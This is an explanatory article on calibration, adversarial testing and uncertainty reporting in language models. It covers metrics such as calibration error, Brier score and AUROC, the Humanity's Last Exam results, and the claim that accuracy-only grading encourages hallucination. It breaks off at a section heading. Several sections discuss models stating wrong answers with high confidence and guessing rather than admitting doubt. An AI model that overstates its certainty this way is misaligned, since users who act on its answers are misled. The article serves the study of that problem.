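# Calibration, adversarial testing and uncertainty reporting as safeguards against brittle reasoning in language models

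## What brittle reasoning is and how confidence is scored

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on the text so far. The best models solve problems in mathematics, medicine and law that most people could not. But a model can solve a problem in one wording and fail when it is reworded without changing its meaning, and it often states the wrong answer as confidently as the right one.

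Evaluators can use three safeguards against brittle reasoning. They can measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. They can use adversarial testing to search for inputs that break the model's reasoning before users encounter them. They can also have the model report its own uncertainty, including by saying "I don't know", and report how uncertain their own test results are. Because these checks happen before or alongside real use, their value depends on predictive validity, meaning how well a test result forecasts behaviour in deployment.

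Published calibration figures are scarce. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration scores. They present the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 report did cover calibration, but later releases did not.

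### Brittle reasoning, missing knowledge and chance

Take this problem:

> A baker makes 48 rolls and packs them in bags of six. She sells five bags. How many rolls are left?

And this one:

> A baker makes 48 rolls, seven of them with poppy seeds, and packs them in bags of six. After she sells five bags, how many rolls are left?

The answer to both is 18. A model that answers 18 to the first and 11 to the second has probably subtracted the poppy-seed rolls, though the question gives no reason to. This is an example of brittle reasoning, which succeeds on a problem but fails when the wording or an irrelevant detail changes, or when a familiar pattern no longer applies. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested the last case by giving language models altered versions of familiar logic puzzles. More often than not, the models used the reasoning that fitted the original puzzle.

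A perturbation is a change to the input, and it is meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the change not remove any information the answer depends on. A language model judged samples of the paper's perturbed questions, with human experts labelling some of the riskier kinds, and 99.8% of the judged cases passed. An adversarial probe, such as the poppy seeds example, is a test input that someone writes, or searches for with a program, because it is likely to make the model fail.

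*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes poor performance from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. Brittle reasoning is the unstable kind, and it is harder to catch because a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) will record a success if it includes only the wording the model gets right.

Brittle reasoning differs from missing knowledge. A model that never learned that a baker's dozen is thirteen will tend to fail every wording of a question about how many rolls are in two baker's dozens. In the poppy-seed problem, the question contains everything the model needs, and the model has just done the same sum correctly. *MemFail* (2026), a test of systems that store facts for a model to use later, includes a case in which the model had a fact but did not apply it. A man named Marek gives his carved wooden coin to people he has known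 for seven years. The system retrieved that rule, and the question specified a friendship of eight years, but the model still answered that he would probably give the coin, though nothing was guaranteed.

*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) points out that most studies of rewording mix the effect of wording with that of domain knowledge, multi-step reasoning, ambiguity or the handling of distractors. A fall in accuracy in these studies therefore has several possible causes.

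An evaluator also needs to rule out chance. Models usually draw their tokens at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Suppose a model solves the rolls problem 80% of the time in either wording. If an evaluator runs each wording once, the model will get the first right and the second wrong in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2), which looks like brittleness but is due to chance. Brittleness shows up as a change in the success rate, which an evaluator can measure only by running each wording repeatedly.

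Romanou and colleagues treat the problem as one of variance. Mark each answer 1 or 0, for every question under every perturbation, and the total variance splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, however they are worded, contribute to the first term, while questions whose result changes with the wording contribute to the second. Suppose two models each answer two questions, with each question worded in two ways. The first model gets one question right both times and the other wrong both times, so all of its variance is stable difficulty. The second gets each question right in one wording and wrong in the other, so all of its variance is brittleness. Both models have 50% accuracy, so an ordinary benchmark score cannot distinguish them.

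In experiments by Romanou and colleagues, meaning-preserving changes accounted for up to half of a model's variance. Typos, stray spaces and similar damage to words lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5. These figures average the drops from the worst such change on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks. Both models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. More importantly, the paper acknowledges that each condition was run only once, so the brittleness term also includes run-to-run variation and is an upper limit on the effect of meaning-preserving changes.

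*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested thirty-eight models on sixty graduate microeconomics problems with and without an irrelevant passage. The models answered each version five times at temperature zero, a setting that suppresses most of the randomness in their output. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Consistency across the five runs, where 1 means the same answer every time, barely changed, from 0.860 without the passage to 0.867 with it when the prompt did not ask for an explanation. Extra noise therefore cannot account for the loss of accuracy. Models that reason by default did become slightly less consistent with the passage, while models with no reasoning mode became more consistent.

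### Where a confidence number comes from

To compare confidence with accuracy, an evaluator needs a number for each answer. There is more than one place to get it.

Token probabilities exist whether or not anyone asks for them. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. Evaluators often adjust for this by taking the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.36 and a length-adjusted score of 0.6. Both figures measure how likely a particular string is to follow a particular text, which need not match the probability that the answer is right. For example, "18" and "eighteen" are the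 same answer, but the probability is split between them.

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives, when asked, that its answer is correct. It requires no access to the model's internals, and it is the kind of confidence a user can read. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that it conflates whether the model has any internal signal of its uncertainty with whether its words convey that signal accurately.

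The other way to score confidence is sample agreement, the share of repeated answers to one question that agree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) drew ten answers per question. If seven of the ten answers are 18 and three are 11, the confidence in 18 is 0.7. This method requires generating ten answers instead of one, and it gives a high score to any error that the model repeats. Akimitsu's runs are not a clean test of sample agreement because of their temperature setting, but they show how an irrelevant passage can lower accuracy without changing agreement.

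A confidence score depends on how it is measured as well as on its source. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read off the token probabilities. The token score averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability.

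The token score also went from worse than stated confidence in the first setting to better in the second. AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Stated confidence reached 0.702 on average, while the token score reached 0.568 in the first setting and 0.757 in the second. Any report that one kind of confidence beats the other therefore has to include the prompt.

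### The formulas

For each of *N* answers, every score below uses a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A model is calibrated over a set of answers if 80% of those it gives at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, stresses that this is a statement about groups and carries no information about any single answer. To estimate it, evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or calibration error for short:

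$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|a_b - \bar{c}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b*, $a_b$ the share of them that are right, and $\bar{c}_b$ their mean confidence. The root-mean-square form squares each gap before averaging and takes the root at the end:

$$\mathrm{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(a_b - \bar{c}_b\bigr)^2}$$

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses this second form, taken from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam on which models also state how sure they are. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. For the same bins, the root-mean-square figure is never smaller than the plain one, so percentages from two papers are comparable only if both used the same form.

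Researchers also choose how to divide predictions into bins. Brom uses fifteen bins of equal width, while *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, puts 100 predictions in each bin. When a bin holds only a few answers, chance alone creates a gap between confidence and accuracy, so the estimated calibration error is too high.

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

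$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model reports *c*. The expected penalty is $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$, which rearranges to $(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The reported number has no influence on the second term, and the first disappears only at *c* = *q*. Reporting the true probability is therefore the best policy, and statisticians call a score with this property proper. (Some papers, Brom's included, add up the squared differences over all the answer options. With two options that doubles the figure.)

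AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{n_{\text{right}} \cdot n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

*W* is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and *T* is the number of ties. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) gives the same rule, with ties worth one half. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which ties count as zero. The two versions can differ substantially when many answers have the same round-number confidence.

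### Ten answers, before and after a rewording

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 0.9 confidence, of which four are right, and five with 0.6 confidence, of which three are right. The 0.9 bin has an accuracy of 0.8, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The 0.6 bin has no gap. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

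Under the Brier score, a right answer given with 0.9 confidence has a penalty of 0.01, and a wrong one has a penalty of 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The total for the ten answers is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.05, so the mean is 0.205.

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in eight pairs (0.9 against 0.6), the two are tied in ten, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in three. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62.

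Now someone rewords all ten questions without changing their meaning. Only two of the five answers at each confidence level are right, but the confidences stay the same, so they give no sign of the change. The gaps become 0.5 and 0.2, the calibration error rises to 0.35, and the Brier score rises to 0.385. There are now 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in six and ties in twelve, so AUROC falls to 12/24, which is chance.

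| | Right | Calibration error | Root-mean-square form | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 7 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| After the rewording | 4 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.385 | 0.50 |
| 70% beside every answer | 7 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

(Ten answers are far too few for a real test, of course. The point is only to show the arithmetic.)

The bottom row shows a different model, which gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the same example. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for picking out errors because the three wrong answers have the same score as the seven right ones. A person with time to double-check three answers might as well pick them at random. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports AUROC alongside the other scores.

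Calibration can also get worse while AUROC stays the same. If 0.9 and 0.6 in the top row become 0.99 and 0.98, the calibration error rises to 0.285, but AUROC stays at 0.62 because the order has not changed.

The Brier score reflects both problems. *AugMix* shows that it equals the square of the root-mean-square calibration error plus the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the levels of confidence. The second term shrinks when the model sorts its answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The sum is 0.005 + 0.200 for the model in the top row and 0 + 0.210 for the 70% model. Their Brier scores are almost equal, but only the first model's confidence helps its user tell right answers from wrong ones. After the rewording, the sum is 0.145 + 0.240, so most of the rise comes from lost calibration.

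### Answering only above a threshold

The simplest way to use a confidence score is to set a threshold τ. The system answers when its confidence reaches τ and otherwise abstains, meaning it declines to answer or passes the question to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out the best rule for trading off errors against refusals.

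Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{share answered} = \frac{N_\tau}{N}, \qquad \text{error rate among answers} = \frac{\text{wrong answers with } c_i \ge \tau}{N_\tau}$$

$N_\tau$ is the number of answers at or above the threshold. Researchers call these quantities coverage and selective risk. They should be reported together because a system can lower its error rate by answering almost nothing. The error rate is undefined for a system that always abstains, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) moves the threshold from 0 to 1, plots the two quantities against each other, and reads the error rate off the curve at 80% and 90% coverage.

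In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 0.8 lets through the five answers at 0.9. With the original wording, the model answers half the questions with an error rate of 20%, compared with 30% if it answers all ten. After the rewording, it still answers half, but the threshold no longer lowers the error rate, which is 60% with or without it.

A better confidence score can bring large gains, though they vary by subject. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for Qwen-7B, a small open model. One averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens, and the other came from having the model check its own answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the self-check lowered the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1% when the model answered 80% of the questions. With a 10% limit on the error rate, the self-check raised the share of questions the model could answer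 from 0.9% to 46.3%.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions, the self-check improved the result from 44.4% to 39.5% with 80% of questions answered. A plain sum of token log-probabilities did better, at 37.5%.

Someone still has to choose the threshold using a sample. Brom tested this with typed decision models, which pick from a list of options and return a probability for each. They are not chatbots, but the threshold works in the same way. It had to keep a promised accuracy among the cases the model decides alone. In 190 evaluations where the new cases resembled the sample, a threshold set from the observed accuracy, with no margin for chance, missed the promised accuracy in 147. Learn then Test, a statistical procedure that includes a margin, met it in all 190. On freshly collected items, though, the rules with a margin, including Learn then Test, missed it in two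 cases out of six.

### The same model on other questions

Calibration depends on both the model and the questions it is asked. Suppose the earlier model, which gives every answer 70% confidence, takes a test where half the questions are easy and half are hard, and it gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Over the whole test it is perfectly calibrated. But if four out of five of its users' questions are hard, it will be right 58% of the time and its calibration error will be 0.12. This error comes only from the different mix of easy and hard questions, since the model and the wording of the questions are the same.

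Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and those it receives in use. The rewording in the ten-answer example is one instance. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports figures for another. In one comparison, models answered each question several times, and the confidence in the most common answer was the average of the probabilities stated with it. The calibration error was 17.6% on familiar data and 30.5% on unfamiliar data. A training method named CalibSFT cut these errors to 9.7% and 18.2%, but the error on unfamiliar data was still slightly higher than the original error on familiar data.

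Confidence thresholds also transfer poorly to new settings. For one of the models in Brom's study, a threshold set in English to guarantee 95% accuracy achieved it in 8 of 51 other language settings. Thresholds set on clean text failed to deliver their guaranteed accuracy on text with ordinary typing errors, and a single well-chosen typo could change a decision even when the model had given it a probability of 0.9999.

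Some evaluators treat test scores as measures of fitness for use. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Salla, Saravanan and Kota, 2026) combines calibration, robustness to perturbation and discrimination into one score between 0 and 1, and describes models scoring 0.8 or above as suitable for deployment with minimal supervision. Its evidence comes from five question-answering datasets and includes no deployed system. The 0.8 cut-off may be sensible, but it was not tested in the study.

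People who measure calibration assume that if a model's confidence matched its accuracy on test questions, it will also match on users' questions. Those who use adversarial testing assume that the failures testers provoke are the kind users will encounter, so a model that passes the tests will also be reliable in ordinary use. Those who rely on uncertainty reporting assume that the doubts a model expresses will mostly concern wrong answers, and that the person or program receiving them will act on them.

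## Humanity's Last Exam: asking models how sure they are

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on which models give a confidence score along with each answer. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, built it with nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, January 2026) describes the exam. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, and the other subjects range from chemistry to classics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer.

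The exam has only one wording of each question, so a wrong answer could come from brittle reasoning or missing knowledge. In either case, users need a warning that the answer may be wrong, and the exam can measure whether a model's stated confidence falls when the questions are too hard for it.

### The prompt, the grading and the 2025 results

Humanity's Last Exam prompts each model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the answer key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. The paper reports root-mean-square calibration error as a percentage.

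In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, reported results for four OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error with random confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
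| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |

For the last column, Han and colleagues kept each model's answers but replaced its confidence scores with random numbers from 0 to 100. Three of the models did much worse than the random numbers. The fourth, o3, had the lowest calibration error in the table and did slightly better than the random numbers, but the difference was not significant. Its confidence scores were spread almost evenly between 0 and 100, and its accuracy did not visibly rise with them, so they were about as informative as random numbers.

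The published errors are also slightly lower than the formula allows. A calibration error can never be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, because sorting the answers into bins can only add to that difference. For o1 the difference is 85 points, but the published error is 83. The software or the set of answers must therefore differ slightly from the description. This hardly matters when the models are 20 points apart, but it is a reason to ignore differences of two or three points.

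### Why better models are not steadily better calibrated

When a model is overconfident at nearly every confidence level, its calibration error is close to its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Between o1 and o3, that difference shrank by about 50 percentage points, because accuracy rose by 12 points and mean confidence fell by 38. Higher accuracy lowers the error only if confidence does not rise by as much.

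Accuracy and calibration are only loosely linked in later models. In the *Nature* results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 21.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 72, and GPT-5 had 25.3% and an error of 50. Both were more accurate than o3 but much worse calibrated. By late 2026, the leading model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had reached 54.8% accuracy with an error of 39. The next two were almost tied on accuracy, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their errors were 20 and 51. The leaderboard gives no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came fourth with 46.1%.

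On an exam this hard, a model can lower its calibration error by stating lower confidence. Han and colleagues checked for this with GSM8K, simple maths problems that the same models nearly always solve. There, o3 was right 96.7% of the time but had a mean confidence of 84% and a calibration error of 24. When the prompt also asked for the reasons behind the confidence score, its mean confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell to 9, although it never gave the reasons. o3 does adjust its confidence to difficulty, averaging 84% on the easy problems and 55% on the exam. But a general tendency to state middling confidence lowers calibration error on the exam and raises it on easy questions.

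The exam's preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model stating 0% confidence in every answer would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, and an error of 100% if they were all right. The objection is correct, but the preprint's reading is reasonable for a model like o1, which gave wrong answers with over 90% confidence on most of the exam.

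### Questions chosen because models failed them

Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on several leading models. The organisers rejected exact-answer questions that the models solved, and multiple-choice questions on which the models did better than guessing. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to expert reviewers.

This selection can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and keep the 300 that model A gets wrong. Model B makes many of the same mistakes as A, while model C's mistakes are unrelated to A's. All three models are perfectly calibrated over the full 1,000 questions.

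| Model | Confidence stated for every question | Right out of all 1,000 | Right out of the 300 kept | Calibration error on the 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the filter) | 70% | 700 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B (similar mistakes) | 80% | 800 | 150 | 0.30 |
| C (unrelated mistakes) | 80% | 800 | 240 | 0.00 |

The row for A assumes that A would give the same answers if it took the test again. If its mistakes were purely due to chance, it would get about 210 of the 300 right on a second attempt and look calibrated again. Real models fall between these two cases. According to the *Nature* paper, chance is one reason models answer any of the exam correctly after the filtering.

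The filter therefore distorts results most for the models that contributors tested their questions on, and then for models that make similar mistakes. The models used for filtering all predate the exam's release in early 2025. Older models have the worst scores, such as GPT-4o with 2.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 89. But newer models are also more capable, so it's impossible to tell from the published figures how much of the improvement comes from being less affected by the filter. A September 2026 version of the exam replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If "easy" means that current models can solve them, the filter now affects those models too.

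Selection does not explain all of the overconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on LifeEval, a task whose questions were not chosen because models had failed them. Given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, the model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from American life tables. For the one-year range, the hardest, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%.

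On easy school science and reading questions, most of the same models were underconfident. Michael and colleagues attribute both results to regression to the mean. If confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, it will fall too little when questions get harder and rise too little when they get easier. Models would be overconfident on a very hard exam even without a filter, and users with easier questions could see underconfidence.

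### Wrong answer keys

A filter that keeps only the questions models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 sound ones. The faulty share rises from 5% to 21%, and human reviewers have to find the faulty questions.

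Several auditors, including the research organisation FutureHouse in 2025, have checked the exam for such errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and listed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score.

On the text-only questions, the repairs raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 39.0% to 46.8% and lowered its calibration error from 40 to 32. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, and its calibration error fell from 45 to 36. The effect was much larger on the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the wording or the answer, with GPT-5.2's accuracy rising from 14.4% to 52.5% and its calibration error falling from 63 to 28. Many of the confident answers that had been marked wrong on those questions were apparently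 correct.

The reported gains may be somewhat overstated. The checkers used answers from leading models as part of their evidence, which could bias the new answer keys towards what models tend to say, although human experts made the final decisions. The team also works for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. Even if the gains are accurate, most of the miscalibration remained. The repairs reduced each model's calibration error by only 7 to 10 points, and the seven models in the comparison still had errors between 32 and 63.

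### The same models on other questions

Claude Opus 4.6 performed quite differently on another test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions handwritten by the first author. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

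GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration was also mixed. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that its mean confidence on this task exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 points, while some other models were overconfident by nearly 30. But in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), the Ultra version substantially overestimated how many of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis it could resolve. Its confidence was still useful for ranking the conjectures, so a mathematician could use it to decide which to try first.

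This makes the exam's calibration error a poor predictor of calibration in use. A high error shows that a model can be very confident and wrong on questions near the limit of its knowledge. To find out whether this also happens with users' questions, a developer would have to measure calibration on a sample of them. The ranking of answers by confidence may carry over better, as the conjectures suggest, but the exam's published results do not include AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

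### GPT-4 before and after post-training

Concern about stated confidence dates to at least 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 report described the model as well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. OpenAI measured the token probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions, not its stated confidence, so the result does not show that GPT-4 would have stated better percentages without post-training.

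Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) suggest in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that human raters cause some of the damage because they tend to prefer confident, coherent answers. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. Developers can also use post-training to make stated confidence more accurate, so post-training need not have the effect seen in GPT-4.

### Does longer reasoning help?

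Hiremath and Hiremath mainly claim that too much reasoning can make a model overconfident. On their account, the model settles on an answer early and builds each later step on it. The text becomes more coherent and the stated confidence rises, but the answer is no more likely to be right.

They tested this with 47 trap questions. In one, a frog climbs three metres up a ten-metre wall each day and slides back two metres each night, and the model has to say how many days it takes to reach the top. (The answer is eight, because on the eighth day the frog gets there before it can slide back.) Four different instructions set how much the model should reason. Only Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, received all four:

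| Reasoning requested | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence minus accuracy (points) | Reported calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2 | 24.9 | 10.4 |
| Step by step | 65.3 | 33.6 | 5.0 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9 | 24.5 | 1.5 |

The calibration errors in the last column cannot be right if they describe the same answers as the other columns, because each is less than half the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Scale's figures were off by a few points on the same check, but here the discrepancy undermines the main result, which is that calibration error rises and falls with the amount of reasoning.

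The other columns, however, show that overconfidence fell by half with the most reasoning. Mean confidence rose from about 95% to 98%, but accuracy rose by 28 points. The data are also limited, since only 574 of 1,368 replies were usable, and the paper acknowledges that unsure replies may have been the most likely to be unusable.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) is also often cited against long reasoning. It asked models to estimate how much confidence scientists had given to statements in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and found that longer reasoning made the estimates too high. This tests knowledge of climate science and its literature, so a model could do badly on it and still estimate accurately how likely its own answers are to be wrong.

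*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that extra reasoning does not improve calibration. The researchers asked models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give a range for each that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. Changing the reasoning effort between low, medium and high made no consistent difference to these rates across nine reasoning models. Widening the ranges with a formula fitted to 30% of the answers brought most of the rates close to 95%.

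The case in favour comes mainly from comparing models trained to reason with models that are not. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, paired six open reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen had a calibration error of 4.2%, against 12.9% for its ordinary counterpart, although their accuracy was almost the same. (Two of the six reasoning models have identical scores throughout the paper's main tables, probably because of a copying error, so the count of 33 may be slightly off.)

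Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence score. In the reasoning models, calibration gradually improved as the reasoning went on. It got worse when the researchers removed the passages where the model considered alternatives or rechecked its work. This is evidence against the idea that the reasoning only builds confidence in an answer the model has already chosen. In one example, the answer stayed the same throughout, but the confidence fell when the model considered another candidate and rose again when the model rejected that candidate.

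LifeEval gives a similar result. The five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for the six ordinary chat models, but their guesses about age at death were only slightly better. Most of the difference in calibration must therefore come from how well the models estimated their chances of being right.

Reasoning training seems to improve the calibration of stated confidence, but the benefit of making one model reason for longer is much less certain. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort. Reasoning training is also not enough by itself on very hard questions, since o1 was a reasoning model and still had a calibration error of 83 on Humanity's Last Exam.

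## Scoring and training that reward admitting doubt

Humanity's Last Exam collects confidence scores from models, but its headline accuracy figure counts "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this kind of grading helps explain why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. The paper builds on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 preprint. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI.

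They argue that the problem starts in pretraining, when learning to predict text puts a model under statistical pressure to make certain errors. Later training could remove many of these errors, but developers evaluate the model with tests that reward guessing.

### How true text can produce false statements

Kalai and colleagues show that a model can learn to make false statements from text that contains none. In their proof, they compare the task of generating statements with the task of sorting them into valid and false. Any language model can sort statements by counting as valid those it gives a probability above some cut-off. A model that sorts badly in this way must also generate errors.

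Take a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones *V* and errors *E*. Half of the statements in the sorting test come from the same source as the pretraining text, which is assumed to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random, and the cut-off is 1/|*E*|. The main theorem then holds for any model:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

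Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_sort is the share of the test that it sorts wrongly. The last term, δ, is the difference between the probability the model gives to the group of statements above the cut-off and that group's real probability in the source. It is a weak measure of calibration. Pretraining should keep δ small, because otherwise the model could fit the text better just by scaling the probabilities of that group up or down.

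Suppose the pretraining text leaves out one person's birthday. Of the 365 possible statements about it, 364 are false. The model can't tell them apart, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model sorts every statement as false. It is wrong about the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_sort is 0.5. No statement is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a model that picks a date at random is wrong.

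A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model matches real text poorly, which makes δ large. For the same reason, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has learned not to state falsehoods to be badly calibrated in this sense. But this kind of calibration concerns the probabilities of pieces of text, so the same model could still state accurate percentages when asked how sure it is.

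For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of false statements after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of one-off items in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. This version assumes that each fact is random, independent of the others and written in only one way. The result fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear in the text many times. It fits less well with titles of books and papers, which models have often invented even though they also tend to appear repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks being worse than a database at storing such things.

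### Why accuracy rewards guessing

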